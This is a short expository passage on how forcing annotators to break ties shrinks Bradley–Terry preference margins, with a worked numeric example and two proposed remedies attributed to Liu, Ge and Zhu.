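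Suppose θ is 2 and A's true margin over B is 1.386. People prefer A 67 per cent of the time, prefer B 11 per cent of the time and see a tie 22 per cent of the time. If annotators have to choose and pick at random when they see a tie, A wins 78 per cent of the comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives a margin of 1.25. Liu, Ge and Zhu proved that forced choices always shrink margins in this way, by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.22 here. The shrinkage never changes the order of the responses, so it matters only for uses that depend on the size of the margin.

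They propose two remedies. One corrects the margin inside the ordinary loss and needs no new labels. The other trains on ties directly and consistently outperformed the ordinary model on a dataset where language models had labelled the ties. They had no human labels with ties to test it on, so their results don't show whether people's ties follow the formula.
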